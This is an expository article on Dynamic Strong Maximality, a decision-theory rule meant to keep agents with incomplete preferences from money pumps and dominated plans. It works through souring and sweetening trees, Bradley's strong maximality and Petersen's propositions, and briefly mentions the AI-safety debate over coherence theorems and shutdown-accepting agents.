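# Dynamic strong maximality: a choice rule that keeps agents with incomplete preferences from pursuing dominated plans

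## Preference gaps, decision trees and money pumps

Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) is a rule for making successive choices with incomplete preferences. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor regards the two as equally good. Several writers have argued that such an agent can make a series of individually defensible choices and end up with something worse than it could have had. Sami Petersen proposed DSM in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong, to prevent this without requiring the agent to rank all its options.

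Decision theory studies how an agent should choose given its wants and beliefs. Its standard account, expected utility theory, assigns a number to each outcome to represent the agent's wants, and the agent prefers the option with the highest probability-weighted average. An agent that fits this account must be able to compare any two options, a condition called completeness. The economist Robert Aumann doubted that completeness describes real people or binds rational ones. Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, starts from the tension between Aumann's doubt and the common view that a rational agent's choices should be consistent over time.

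### Gaps and indifference

An agent has preferences over prospects. A prospect may be an outcome, such as a week at the beach, or a lottery over outcomes, such as a coin toss between the beach and a painting course. The agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≿ Y, if it likes X at least as much as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, if X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. It is indifferent, written X ~ Y, if both hold. If neither holds, the agent has a preference gap between X and Y, and its preferences are incomplete.

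Indifference and a preference gap look alike in a single choice, since either way the agent may pick either option. The difference shows when one option gets slightly better. Kay, a character in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), can take a six-day beach holiday with her children or a two-month course in oil painting, and neither is better for her than the other. If the holiday is extended to seven days, Kay prefers it to the six-day holiday but still does not rank it above the course. Had she been indifferent between the original options, she would now prefer the holiday to the course, so she has a preference gap.

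The last step assumes that if X ≻ Y and Y ~ Z, then X ≻ Z. Someone who rejects this principle can insist that Kay is indifferent after all. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) study the exact conditions under which arguments of this kind establish incompleteness, and treat the small improvement as one of three variants. They add that the arguments need not reveal any obstacle to rational choice, and that one can make a case for such an obstacle only if the preferences are complete.

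In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) treats insensitivity to small changes as part of what a preference gap is. He points out that relabeling every case of indifference in a complete ranking as a gap would leave the agent no easier to exploit. He therefore requires a gap to survive at least some "sourings" of one of the two options. A souring is a version of an option that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same, and a sweetening is the reverse. He also assumes, more contestably, that a gap that survives some sourings of one option also survives some sourings of the other. A gap need not survive every souring, so Kay may well choose the painting course over a single afternoon at the beach without hesitation.

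Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add numbers whose sum it has never stored. On that view, Kay has a preference gap because she would still have no ranking after comparing the options, not because she has yet to think about them.

### Two small trees

A decision tree is a diagram of a series of choices. The agent chooses a branch at each choice node, an event such as the weather determines the branch at each chance node, and the agent receives an outcome at each end point. A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent may reach while following it. If a plan runs through a chance node, its result is a lottery. A plan is dominated if the agent strictly prefers the result of another plan in the same tree. If there is a preference gap between the results of two plans, neither plan dominates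 the other.

An agent prefers prospect A+ to A and A to A−, and has a preference gap between a fourth prospect, B, and each of these three. Kay's case fits this pattern if A+ is seven days at the beach, A is six, A− is five and B is the painting course, assuming that losing a day also doesn't close her gap.

In the *souring tree*, which Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump, the agent either keeps A or moves to a second node, where it chooses between B and A−. In the *sweetening tree*, it either takes A or moves to a second node, where it chooses between A+ and B. Each tree has three plans, one of which is dominated.

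| Tree | Plan | Result | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | Keep A | A | – |
| Souring | Move on, take B | B | – |
| Souring | Move on, take A− | A− | Keep A |
| Sweetening | Take A | A | Move on, take A+ |
| Sweetening | Move on, take A+ | A+ | – |
| Sweetening | Move on, take B | B | – |

An agent that looks only one step ahead treats each choice as if it were its last. Suppose Kay chooses this way and has booked six days at the beach. A travel agent offers to swap the booking for the painting course. She has a preference gap between the two, so she may accept, and she does. The travel agent then offers to swap the course for five days at the beach. She has a preference gap between these as well, so she may accept again. If she does, she ends up with five days at the beach instead of six and has gained nothing in return.

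The sweetening tree begins with the same offer, the course in exchange for Kay's six days at the beach. This time, if she accepts, the travel agent will offer her seven days in exchange for the course. Kay does not look that far ahead, so she may decline the first offer and end up with six days, when accepting both would have given her seven.

A natural safeguard is to swap only for something one strictly prefers. This protects Kay in the first tree, where she keeps her six days. In the second tree it guarantees the bad result, because she always refuses the course and so is never offered the seventh day. Testing a rule for agents with gaps therefore requires both trees, since a rule could pass the first just by refusing swaps between options where the agent has no preference, and the second just by accepting them.

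The Encyclopedia illustrates the souring tree with an example from the philosopher John Broome. God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Abraham can refuse to set out (A), or he can travel to the foot of the mountain and then either sacrifice Isaac (B) or turn back (A−). Broome supposes that nobody can determinately weigh obedience to God against the life of a son. Setting out is then defensible, and so is turning back, but turning back is definitely worse than never having left, because by then the trust between father and son has suffered badly.

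### Money pumps

A money pump is a sequence of choices that leads an agent to a sure loss. The classic kind works on preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson opens with a professor in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. The dean charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps the professor has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

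This dean's scheme would fail against a professor who knew all the offers in advance, because the professor would accept the first swap and refuse the second. A cleverer dean changes the order. He first asks for $20 to leave the professor in the full professorship. If the professor refuses, he offers the associate post for free, and if the professor refuses that too, the assistant post. The professor would accept the last offer. Knowing this, the professor would take the associate post at the second offer, since it is better than the assistant post. The first offer is therefore a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post, and the professor pays as long as the margin of preference exceeds $20. The professor could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing every offer.

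This pump is *forcing* because the agent's preferences require it to go along at every step. A pump is *non-forcing* if no step goes against the agent's preferences but at least one is optional. Both trees in the table are non-forcing, since the agent's preferences allow the bad plan but don't require it. In the souring tree, the agent may keep A at the first node, and if it moves on, it may still take B at the second. In the sweetening tree, it may move on, and then neither of its options is worse than A.

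Gustafsson says the souring tree is a poor way to make money, because the agent may stop at B, and the would-be exploiter has then just traded one thing for another. But he still considers it irrational to make both trades, since the agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. Petersen wants to rule out the possibility of such a loss as well, and he uses two standards. An agent is *unexploitable* if it is immune to every forcing money pump, and *opportunistic* if it is also immune to the non-forcing ones, so that it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain.

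Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it meets both standards, and he notes that opportunism already implies unexploitability. Any plan an agent is required to take is also one it is permitted to take, so an agent that is never permitted to take a dominated plan is never required to take one, and is therefore invulnerable exactly when it is opportunistic.

### Choosing over time

Whether an agent falls into these trees depends on how it looks ahead, and decision theorists distinguish three main ways of doing so.

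An agent using *naive choice* considers all the plans still available, picks one whose result is acceptable, and takes that plan's next step. At the next node, it repeats this with the plans that remain. It never considers whether it will follow through on the plan it has picked.

*Sophisticated choice* uses backward induction. The agent first predicts what it would choose at the last nodes of the tree, then takes those predictions as given when it decides at earlier ones.

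*Resolute choice*, which Petersen credits to Edward McClennen's 1990 work, means choosing a plan once, by its result, and keeping to it even at a node where the agent, judging afresh, would prefer to do something else.

Suppose both agents follow maximality, the usual rule for incomplete preferences, on which an option is acceptable if the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it. The naive agent avoids A in the sweetening tree, because it can reach A+ and so A is unacceptable from the start. In the souring tree, however, it can still end up with A−. Both A and B are acceptable at the first node, so it may set out for B. At the second node only A− and B remain, and because there is a preference gap between them, it may take A−. The resolute agent avoids this, because moving on and then taking A− was never an acceptable plan.

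A sophisticated agent with a preference gap at the second node cannot predict which option it will pick there, so it does not know what moving on is worth. Petersen's 2024 talk *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps* presented the general result that, even for preferences without cycles, maximality and backward induction do not guarantee that an agent's later choices agree with its earlier plans.

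Gustafsson repairs backward induction by adding a principle of precaution. Roughly, the agent should not take a step that might leave it worse off than the alternative and could not leave it better off. With this principle, the agent correctly keeps A in the souring tree and moves on in the sweetening tree. Gustafsson then uses the same principle to build a *forcing* pump against agents with preference gaps.

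Suppose that Kay has six days at the beach and knows that she will receive four offers in turn: five days, four days, the painting course, and a slightly shorter painting course. Accepting any offer ends the sequence, and refusing all four leaves her with the six days. At the last offer, she has a gap between six days and the shorter course, so she might choose either. At the third offer, refusing the full course could therefore leave her with the shorter one, and could not bring her anything she prefers to the full course. Precaution requires her to accept. At the second offer, she has a gap between four days and the full course, so she might choose either. At the first offer, refusing could therefore leave her with four days, which is worse than five, or with the full course, which is no better than five days. So she must accept five days, although she could have kept six by refusing every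 offer.

I think any argument of this kind holds only as far as its assumptions do. The most important one here is what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the assumption that the rational status of an option at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Without it, Kay could count the fact that she had just turned down the full course as a reason against the shorter one. She would then have no reason to fear the fourth offer, and the argument would fail at its first step.

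### The dispute behind the rule

These puzzles reached AI safety through a claim about capable agents. According to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), people in the field had for about fifteen years cited theorems said to show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. If that were true, a sufficiently advanced AI system would presumably not have preference gaps for long. Thornley replied that no such theorems exist. There are money-pump arguments, but he stressed that they depend on substantive assumptions, one of which he considered probably false.

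Thornley proposed preference gaps as a way to design AI agents that accept shutdown. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) replied that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy, because the agent could do better by its own standards if it committed in advance to filling its gaps. John Wentworth had taken the opposite view four years earlier, when he wrote that there was nothing inherently wrong with such preferences.

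"Dominated" can mean more than one thing in this exchange. An agent's preferences may require it to pursue a dominated plan or merely permit it to, and the best plan within a decision tree may still be worse than a commitment made before the tree began. Petersen's post addresses the first two possibilities and presents a choice rule under which, he claimed, an agent with preference gaps is both opportunistic and unexploitable.

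## The rule: strong maximality and its dynamic version

DSM builds on strong maximality, the philosopher Richard Bradley's rule for a single choice. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) distinguishes the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require, and the choice the agent actually makes. If someone takes a banana when she could have had an apple, an observer learns that her preferences permitted the banana but not that they ruled out the apple, since she may be indifferent between the two or have a preference gap. A choice rule therefore returns a set of permissible options. When the set has several members, something other than preference decides among them, such as a social convention or which option happened to catch the agent's eye.

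### Consistency without transitivity

Decision theorists usually require preferences to be transitive, meaning that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Kay's preferences are transitive. She prefers seven days at the beach to six, six to five, and seven to five, and no chain of preferences links any of the holidays to the painting course.

Transitivity can, however, force a comparison. An agent with X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z must also have X ≿ Z, so it can't have a gap between X and Z. Bradley thinks that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, and he concludes that it doesn't require transitive ones either, because transitivity can require a ranking that the agent has no grounds for.

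His example is a teacher who has only a range of scores for each of three students.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and the two are level in English. Bob and Carol are each clearly better at one subject, so she ranks them equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and she leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, because she ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol. Bradley holds that she may do so but need not.

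Transitivity would still fail if we swapped the labels in this example. Swapping them might make sense, since two students who overlap in both subjects look more like equals, and two with opposite strengths look more like a preference gap. Carol would then be equal to Ann, and Ann would still be above Bob, so transitivity would require the teacher to rank Carol above Bob. But the teacher would have a preference gap between those two.

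In place of transitivity, Bradley adopts a weaker condition that Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976. Preferences are *Suzumura consistent* if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. That is, if X₁ ≿ X₂, X₂ ≿ X₃ and so on up to Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁. Transitivity would require X₁ ≿ Xₙ, whereas Suzumura consistency also allows X₁ and Xₙ to be unranked. The teacher may leave Ann and Carol unranked, but she may not rank Carol above Ann.

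For agents with complete preferences, Suzumura consistency is equivalent to transitivity. Suppose such an agent has X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z. It must either weakly prefer X to Z or strictly prefer Z to X. Suzumura consistency rules out the strict preference, so X ≿ Z, as transitivity requires. Bradley also cites Suzumura's proof that preferences, with or without gaps, have a completion if and only if they are Suzumura consistent. A completion is a complete and transitive ranking that agrees with all of the original preferences.

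Bradley adds that Suzumura-consistent preferences are not vulnerable to money pumps. This is true of pumps that run on a cycle, like the one the dean used on the professor, but not of non-forcing pumps in general. Kay's preferences are transitive, and hence Suzumura consistent, yet they permit her to lose a day at the beach in the souring tree. Agents with consistent preferences also need a suitable choice rule to guarantee that they avoid such losses.

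### Strong maximality for a single choice

Economists often use a rule called optimality, which permits an option only if the agent weakly prefers it to every other option. If Kay has a preferential gap between the beach and the painting course, she weakly prefers neither to the other, so when these are her only options, optimality permits neither. Maximality avoids this problem by ruling out an option only if the agent strictly prefers another one.

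Bradley thinks maximality permits too much. He holds that preference-based choice should meet two requirements. First, an agent should never choose an option when it strictly prefers another available option. Second, if it is indifferent between two available options, both or neither should be permissible. Maximality always meets the first requirement but can violate the second.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between X and Y, strictly prefers Z to Y, and has a preference gap between X and Z. (Carol, Bob and Ann fit this pattern, in that order.) Under maximality the agent may not choose Y, because Z is better, but it may choose X, because neither Y nor Z is better than X. Maximality therefore permits X and forbids Y even though the agent is indifferent between them.

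*Strong maximality* removes X as well. It works by elimination:

1. Drop every option to which the agent strictly prefers some other option in the set.
2. Drop every remaining option that the agent regards as exactly as good as one already dropped.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more options drop out.

In the example, Y drops out at step 1 because the agent prefers Z to it. X drops out at step 2 because the agent is indifferent between X and Y. Z stays because the agent prefers nothing to it and isn't indifferent between Z and either dropped option. The repetition matters when indifference forms a chain. If there were a fourth option W, and the agent were indifferent between W and X but had gaps between W and both Y and Z, then W would drop out one round after X.

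The three rules differ as follows in this example.

| Options on offer | Optimality | Maximality | Strong maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X, Y | X, Y | X, Y |
| X and Z | none | X, Z | X, Z |
| X, Y and Z | none | X, Z | Z |

Bradley considers the objection that his rule tacitly reintroduces the transitivity of indifference, since it treats options at the two ends of a chain of indifference alike. He replies that the elimination procedure doesn't need this assumption, because at each step the agent consults only preferences it already has. The table partly supports him. If X and Z were the only options, an agent with transitive preferences would have to choose Z, whereas an agent that follows strong maximality may choose either.

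This has a drawback. X is permissible when the only alternative is Y or the only alternative is Z, but not when all three options are available, even though the agent prefers neither Y nor Z to X. Under maximality, a new option can make X impermissible only if the agent strictly prefers the new option to X. Under strong maximality, adding Y is enough, although the agent would reject Y. Bradley proves that this cannot happen when a preference always carries over indifference, so that Z ≻ Y and Y ~ X imply Z ≻ X, but he does not want to require this principle. Someone who finds it odd that Y should matter here has a reason to accept the principle or to keep ordinary maximality.

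### When the rule selects something

Because strong maximality drops options repeatedly, it can drop them all when preferences are not Suzumura consistent. Suppose that an agent is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, but strictly prefers Z to X. X drops out because the agent prefers Z to it. Y then drops out because the agent is indifferent between it and X, and Z drops out because the agent is indifferent between it and Y, so no options remain.

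Bradley proves that strong maximality selects at least one option from every non-empty finite set if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

Consistency is necessary because the rule eliminates every option when the agent is offered exactly the options in a cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. The option on the losing side of the strict preference drops out. The agent weakly prefers it to the next option in the cycle, which drops out at step 1 if that preference is strict and at step 2 if the agent is indifferent. The same reasoning eliminates the rest of the cycle.

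To see that consistency is sufficient, group the options so that two belong together if a chain of indifference connects them. Strong maximality rejects a whole group if the agent strictly prefers some option in the set to at least one member of the group. If the rule rejected every group, one could start from any group, move to an option the agent strictly prefers to one of its members, and repeat from that option's group. With finitely many groups, this path would eventually return to a group it had already visited, forming a cycle of indifference and strict preference, which Suzumura consistency forbids.

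If preferences are transitive, strong maximality and ordinary maximality always agree. Suppose strong maximality rules out X. Then a chain of indifference connects X to some Y, and the agent strictly prefers some available Z to Y. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between X and Y, so it strictly prefers Z to X. Ordinary maximality therefore rules out X too.

So Bradley's refinement makes no difference to Kay, because her preferences are transitive and she isn't indifferent between any two options in the souring and sweetening trees. The PhilPeople abstract of Petersen's later paper also concerns agents with incomplete but transitive preferences, for whom the two rules coincide. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses the more general condition because Petersen wanted results that readers could accept whether or not they doubt transitivity.

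For agents with intransitive preferences, strong maximality does help in a series of choices. With the same X, Y and Z, suppose the agent can either take Z or move on to a choice between X and Y. Under maximality it may move on, intending to take X. But it likes X and Y equally, so it may then take Y, even though it strictly prefers Z and could have had it. Under strong maximality, X is not permissible at the first node, so the agent takes Z.

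### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Strong maximality alone doesn't protect Kay. It agrees with ordinary maximality for preferences like hers, so it still permits her to swap six days at the beach (A) for the painting course (B) in the souring tree, and then swap the course for five days at the beach (A−).

Petersen's rule adds a condition about earlier nodes. As *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* states it in words, DSM permits a plan at a node just in case:

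- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available at that node, and
- (b) no other plan that meets (a) was more choiceworthy than it at an earlier node.

Only (a) applies at the first node of a tree, since there is no earlier node. Petersen describes (b) as a partial tie-breaker. It compares only plans that have already passed (a), so an agent following DSM, unlike a resolute one, never has to choose against its current preferences.

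The rest depends on which of two natural readings we give "more choiceworthy". On the *preference reading*, one plan was more choiceworthy than another if the agent strictly preferred it. On the *permission reading*, one plan was more choiceworthy than another if it was strongly maximal at the earlier node and the other was not.

The readings give different results at the second node of the souring tree. B and A− both meet (a). On the preference reading, A− also meets (b), because Kay never preferred the painting course to five days at the beach. She did prefer keeping A to A−, but A is no longer available, so it is not among the plans compared in (b). She may therefore take A−, and DSM fails in the case Petersen introduced it to handle. On the permission reading, B was strongly maximal at the first node, and A− was not, because A was available and better. So A− fails (b), and Kay has to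 take the course.

According to one sentence in the post's summary, the agent should pick any acceptable plan that "wasn't previously strictly dominated by any other such plan". Taken literally, this permits A−, because the plan that dominated it is no longer acceptable. The sentence therefore favours the preference reading.

The post's results show that the permission reading is correct. Petersen derives from DSM that, when outcomes are certain, an agent that replans at every node can reach exactly the end points that were strongly maximal at the start. A− was not one of them, so this result would be false if Kay were allowed to take it. Petersen also explains the consistency theorem behind this result as requiring that the agent's past self would agree to any continuation the agent later finds acceptable, and Kay's past self would not agree to A−.

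The preference reading would also make (b) redundant whenever outcomes are certain and preferences stay the same. If Kay strictly preferred one available plan to another at an earlier node, she still does, so the worse plan already fails (a).

Petersen's treatment of agents that discover new options along the way provides further support. In one case, an agent reliably picks one of two options despite having a preference gap between them. A tie-breaker based on strict preference between those two options could not produce that behaviour.

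The permission reading can be put in symbols. The following formula is a reconstruction from Petersen's verbal statement and results, not a quotation. Suppose that the agent has passed through nodes n₀, n₁, … and is now at nₖ. Let Ω(n) be the set of plans available at node n, and let SM(Ω(n)) be the strongly maximal ones. For a plan p available at nₖ, let pʲ be the plan, viewed from the earlier node nⱼ, of going to nₖ and then following p. DSM permits p at nₖ if and only if:

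- (a) p ∈ SM(Ω(nₖ)), and
- (b) there is no q ∈ SM(Ω(nₖ)) and no j < k such that qʲ ∈ SM(Ω(nⱼ)) and pʲ ∉ SM(Ω(nⱼ)).

If outcomes are certain, (b) cannot exclude every plan that (a) lets through. A plan that is strongly maximal at one node stays strongly maximal at later nodes for as long as it remains available, because losing alternatives never makes an option worse by comparison. So while a plan remains available, it can only go from impermissible to permissible under strong maximality. Of the available plans, (b) keeps those that became permissible earliest, and at least one such plan exists if (a) lets any through.

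### How gaps make the tie-breaker necessary

An agent without gaps doesn't need (b) when outcomes are certain. Bradley discusses a property called *set expansion*, which requires that if two options are both permissible in some set, and one of them is still permissible when more options are added, then the other is too. Agents with complete and transitive preferences always satisfy this. They find two options permissible in the same set only if they are indifferent between them, and then any option better than one is also better than the other.

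The property can fail when preferences have gaps. Bradley gives a case in which an agent cannot compare two options, then gains a third that it prefers to one of them but cannot compare with the other. Only one of the original two remains permissible, and Bradley says this is the right result.

His three options match A−, B and A, and the souring tree presents them in reverse. At the first node Kay chooses from the larger set, in which B is permissible and A− is not. At the second node she chooses from the smaller set, in which strong maximality permits both. Moving through the tree therefore makes A− permissible again after she had good reason to reject it. Under (b), she continues to reject A− because B, which she never had to reject, is still available.

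By adding (b), Petersen gives up the idea that an option is permissible whenever the agent doesn't strictly prefer any available option to it. Others have questioned that idea in response to similar puzzles. In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley describes an agent who faces a series of choices between a scuba diving holiday and a safari and cannot compare the two. He uses this example to show that three plausible claims cannot all be true, and his solution suggests that the relation between preference and rational permission is subtler than people usually assume.

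### The two trees node by node

The table applies both conditions at every node of the two trees. A dash means that a plan has already failed (a).

| Tree | Node | Plan | Meets (a)? | Meets (b)? | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souring | First | Keep A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Souring | First | Move on, take B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Souring | First | Move on, take A− | No: A is better | – | No |
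| Souring | Second | Take B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Souring | Second | Take A− | Yes | No: B was permissible earlier, A− was not | No |
| Sweetening | First | Take A | No: A+ is better | – | No |
| Sweetening | First | Move on, take A+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sweetening | First | Move on, take B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sweetening | Second | Take A+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sweetening | Second | Take B | Yes | Yes | Yes |

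In the souring tree, Kay may keep her six days at the beach (A) or swap them for the painting course (B). If she swaps, she must refuse the later offer of five days. She therefore ends up with A or B.

In the sweetening tree, Kay must accept the first swap because both of her permissible plans begin with it. She doesn't have to prefer the painting course to six days at the beach, because accepting lets her either keep the course or exchange it for seven days at the beach, and she has no preference between those. She ends up with A+ or B, never A.

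In the sweetening tree, Kay avoids the dominated plan by comparing whole plans instead of single steps, and (b) excludes nothing. In the souring tree, comparing whole plans at each node is not enough, so (b) has to exclude A− at the second node. An agent that used (b) but looked only one step ahead could still take A in the sweetening tree, because at the first node it would compare only A and B.

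DSM doesn't commit Kay to the plan she started with. Suppose she moves on in the sweetening tree meaning to take the painting course, and then feels like going to the beach instead. She may take the seven days at the beach, because that plan was also permissible from the start. A resolute agent that had chosen the course would have to stay with it. DSM only prevents Kay from switching to a plan that was impermissible earlier while a plan that was permissible earlier is still available.

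The rule also lets Kay escape the forcing pump that Gustafsson built with his principle of precaution. At the start, the two strongly maximal results are six days (from refusing all four offers) and the full painting course. The slightly shorter course that comes last is not strongly maximal, because the full course is better. If she has refused the first three offers, she has a gap at the fourth between the shorter course and her six days, so both meet (a). Only six days was permissible earlier, so she has to refuse. Kay can predict this at the third offer, so she knows that refusing the full course will leave her with six days. She therefore has no reason to accept the five days at the beginning to avoid something worse.

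For this to work, what DSM permits Kay to choose at a node has to depend on how she got there. If her choices had begun at the second node of the souring tree, with only the painting course and five days at the beach on offer, DSM would permit either. So the rule conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, and philosophers disagree about whether an option that is no longer available can give an agent a reason for anything.

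### Thornley's earlier policy

In *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023), Thornley had already proposed a policy that depends on past choices. Under this policy, an agent that has turned down an option should not later choose anything it strictly disprefers to that option. A reply posted under *Why Not Subagents?* made the same general point against Wentworth and Lorell, objecting that they had considered only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences, a myopic veto rule.

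Thornley's policy and DSM lead to the same result in the souring tree. If Kay gives up her six days, she has turned down A. She strictly prefers A to A−, so the policy forbids A− and leaves her with the painting course.

Thornley's policy and DSM reach this verdict by different comparisons. Under Thornley's policy, Kay compares A− with A, an option she has lost. Under DSM, she compares A− with B, an option she still has, and asks which of the two was permissible when A was available. Under DSM, A matters only because it made A− impermissible at the first node.

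The difference matters in the sweetening tree. At the first node Kay has not yet turned anything down, so Thornley's policy does not stop her from taking A, and she then never gets the chance to take A+. The policy protects her against giving up something good for something worse, but it does not by itself make her look ahead to a gain. For that, she would need to combine it with a rule for comparing plans in advance, such as clause (a).

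DSM and Thornley's policy also differ if the agent makes a mistake. Suppose Kay accidentally gives up her six days and can then choose only between five days and four. She strictly prefers the six days she gave up to either option, so Thornley's policy forbids both and leaves her with no permissible choice. Under DSM she takes the five days, since (a) excludes the four days because five are better. Neither option was permissible at the start, so (b) does not distinguish between them.

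Apart from such mistakes, when outcomes are certain and preferences are transitive, the two agree about what an agent may do once it has begun to follow DSM. If Kay has turned down an option that she prefers to A−, then A− was impermissible at the earlier node. Because she has followed DSM so far, some plan that was permissible at the start is still open to her, so (b) excludes A−. Conversely, if (b) excludes a plan that meets (a), the agent must have passed up something it prefers to that plan.

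This agreement assumes that an agent turns down an option whenever it takes a branch from which it can no longer reach that option. Thornley's wording fits a direct offer, such as a proposal to swap one holiday for another. It is less clear what an agent has turned down when it passes over a branch that would have led to several further choices, some of which it would never have made. DSM avoids this question because it applies to plans, and a decision tree fixes which plans are available at each node.

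## What is proved when every outcome is certain

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also gives general results, beyond the two small trees, for trees without chance nodes, where each plan leads to one known end point. Petersen proves separate results for agents that look one step ahead, replan at every node, plan backward or commit to a plan, because decision theorists disagree about the right way to choose over time. All of the results assume that the tree is finite and that the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent and don't change along the way. The proofs below are reconstructed from Petersen's verbal statements.

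### Looking one step ahead

By Proposition 1, an agent is unexploitable if its preferences are Suzumura consistent and it follows ordinary strong maximality, looking only one step ahead. Unlike DSM, this rule does not take earlier nodes into account.

Suppose a forcing pump leads the agent through a series of swaps from X₀ to X₁ and so on to Xₙ, and the agent strictly prefers X₀ to Xₙ. At each swap the agent could have kept what it had, but because the pump is forcing, strong maximality must permit only the new option. When there are two options, strong maximality rules one out only if the agent strictly prefers the other. So the agent strictly prefers X₁ to X₀, X₂ to X₁, and so on up to Xₙ. Since it also strictly prefers X₀ to Xₙ, its strict preferences form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency forbids.

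The argument also works when the exploiter offers several options at once. If strong maximality rules out the agent's current holding and permits only one option, then a chain of weak preferences, at least one of them strict, leads from that option down to the holding. Joining the chains from successive trades gives the same kind of forbidden cycle.

The proof doesn't cover swaps that the agent's preferences allow but don't require, such as the two in the souring tree through which Kay loses a day at the beach.

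Petersen describes the one-step agent as an intentionally weak assumption, meant to show that the agent needs no knowledge of the future. But this doesn't guarantee that an agent that does know the future is safe too. In Gustafsson's pump with four offers, if Kay looks one step ahead, she refuses five days and then four, because she prefers the six she has. She has to accept five only if she foresees the later offers and follows Gustafsson's principle of precaution.

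Foresight can also hurt agents whose preferences run in a circle. Wlodek Rabinowicz recounts in *Money Pump with Foresight* that he once thought backward induction would protect them from any money pump. In 1997 he found a pump that works on an agent that reasons backward, as long as the exploiter keeps returning with offers, so agents that look ahead need their own guarantees.

### Replanning at every node

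Proposition 2 covers naive choice, in which the agent applies DSM afresh at each node, picks a permitted plan and takes its next step. According to the proposition, if the agent has moved in this way from the first node n₀ to a later node nₖ, then DSM permits a plan at nₖ if and only if, at n₀, it permitted going to nₖ and following that plan. So as the agent moves, no new plans become permitted, and the only plans that stop being permitted are those no longer available.

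**The agent loses no permissions.** Suppose a plan p was strongly maximal at n₀ and is still available at nₖ. Then p could fail to be strongly maximal at nₖ only if a chain of indifference through plans available there connected p to some plan y, and the agent strictly preferred another available plan z to y. But every plan available at nₖ was also available at n₀, so the same chain and z would already have eliminated p at n₀. Hence p is strongly maximal at nₖ and meets clause (a). By the same reasoning, p was strongly maximal at every node in between, so it also meets clause (b), which excludes only plans that failed to be strongly maximal at an earlier node.

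This step relies on a property that Petersen calls Set Contraction, under which an option that is permissible in a set stays permissible when other options are removed.

**The agent gains no permissions.** At n₀ only clause (a) applies, so DSM permits exactly the strongly maximal plans. The agent's first step, to n₁, belongs to one of these plans, q. At n₁, q is still available and, by the previous argument, still strongly maximal. Because q was also strongly maximal at n₀, clause (b) excludes every plan that was not. The agent's next step must therefore belong to a plan that was permissible from the start, and the same argument applies at n₂ and every later node.

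Gustafsson's four offers show both halves at work if Kay refuses each in turn.

| Offer she faces | Results still available | Strongly maximal | Permitted by DSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five days | Five days, four days, full course, shorter course, six days | Full course, six days | Full course, six days |
| Four days | Four days, full course, shorter course, six days | Full course, six days | Full course, six days |
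| Full course | Full course, shorter course, six days | Full course, six days | Full course, six days |
| Shorter course | Shorter course, six days | Shorter course, six days | Six days |

Only at the last offer does clause (b) exclude anything.

The condition that the agent has followed DSM so far is necessary. If Kay accidentally gives up her six days and reaches a second node that offers only five days or four, she gains permission to choose the five days, which DSM ruled out at the first node.

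DSM can still protect her after such a slip. If she follows it from the second node onward, the proof applies with that node as the starting point, so she does as well as she still can. She has lost one day, but she won't lose another by taking four.

### Which end points the agent can reach

Petersen derives a corollary from Proposition 2 that a naive agent using DSM can reach every strongly maximal end point of the tree and no others. It can reach each of them because, if it picks a strongly maximal plan at the start, DSM keeps permitting that plan and the agent may follow it to the end. It can reach no others because any result DSM permits at the last choice was also permitted at the start.

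Opportunism follows immediately, because strong maximality first rules out any option if the agent strictly prefers another. The agent can't end with a result if it strictly prefers another one in the tree, so it is also unexploitable.

The corollary also limits how much DSM can forbid. For an agent with transitive preferences, the strongly maximal end points are the undominated ones, and the agent may reach all of them. No rule that keeps an agent away from dominated end points could leave it more options. According to its abstract, Petersen's later paper on PhilPeople characterises the "most permissive" preference-based rule for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences, which suggests that he came to treat this freedom as a central aim.

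When preferences are not transitive, the corollary is stricter than opportunism requires. Suppose Bradley's teacher has to give a prize to Ann, Bob or Carol. She ranks Bob below Ann and level with Carol, but she does not strictly prefer Ann to Carol. Strong maximality rules out Bob because he ranks below Ann, and it rules out Carol because she ranks level with Bob. A teacher using DSM can therefore never give Carol the prize, although doing so would not forgo a sure gain.

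### Two kinds of dynamic inconsistency

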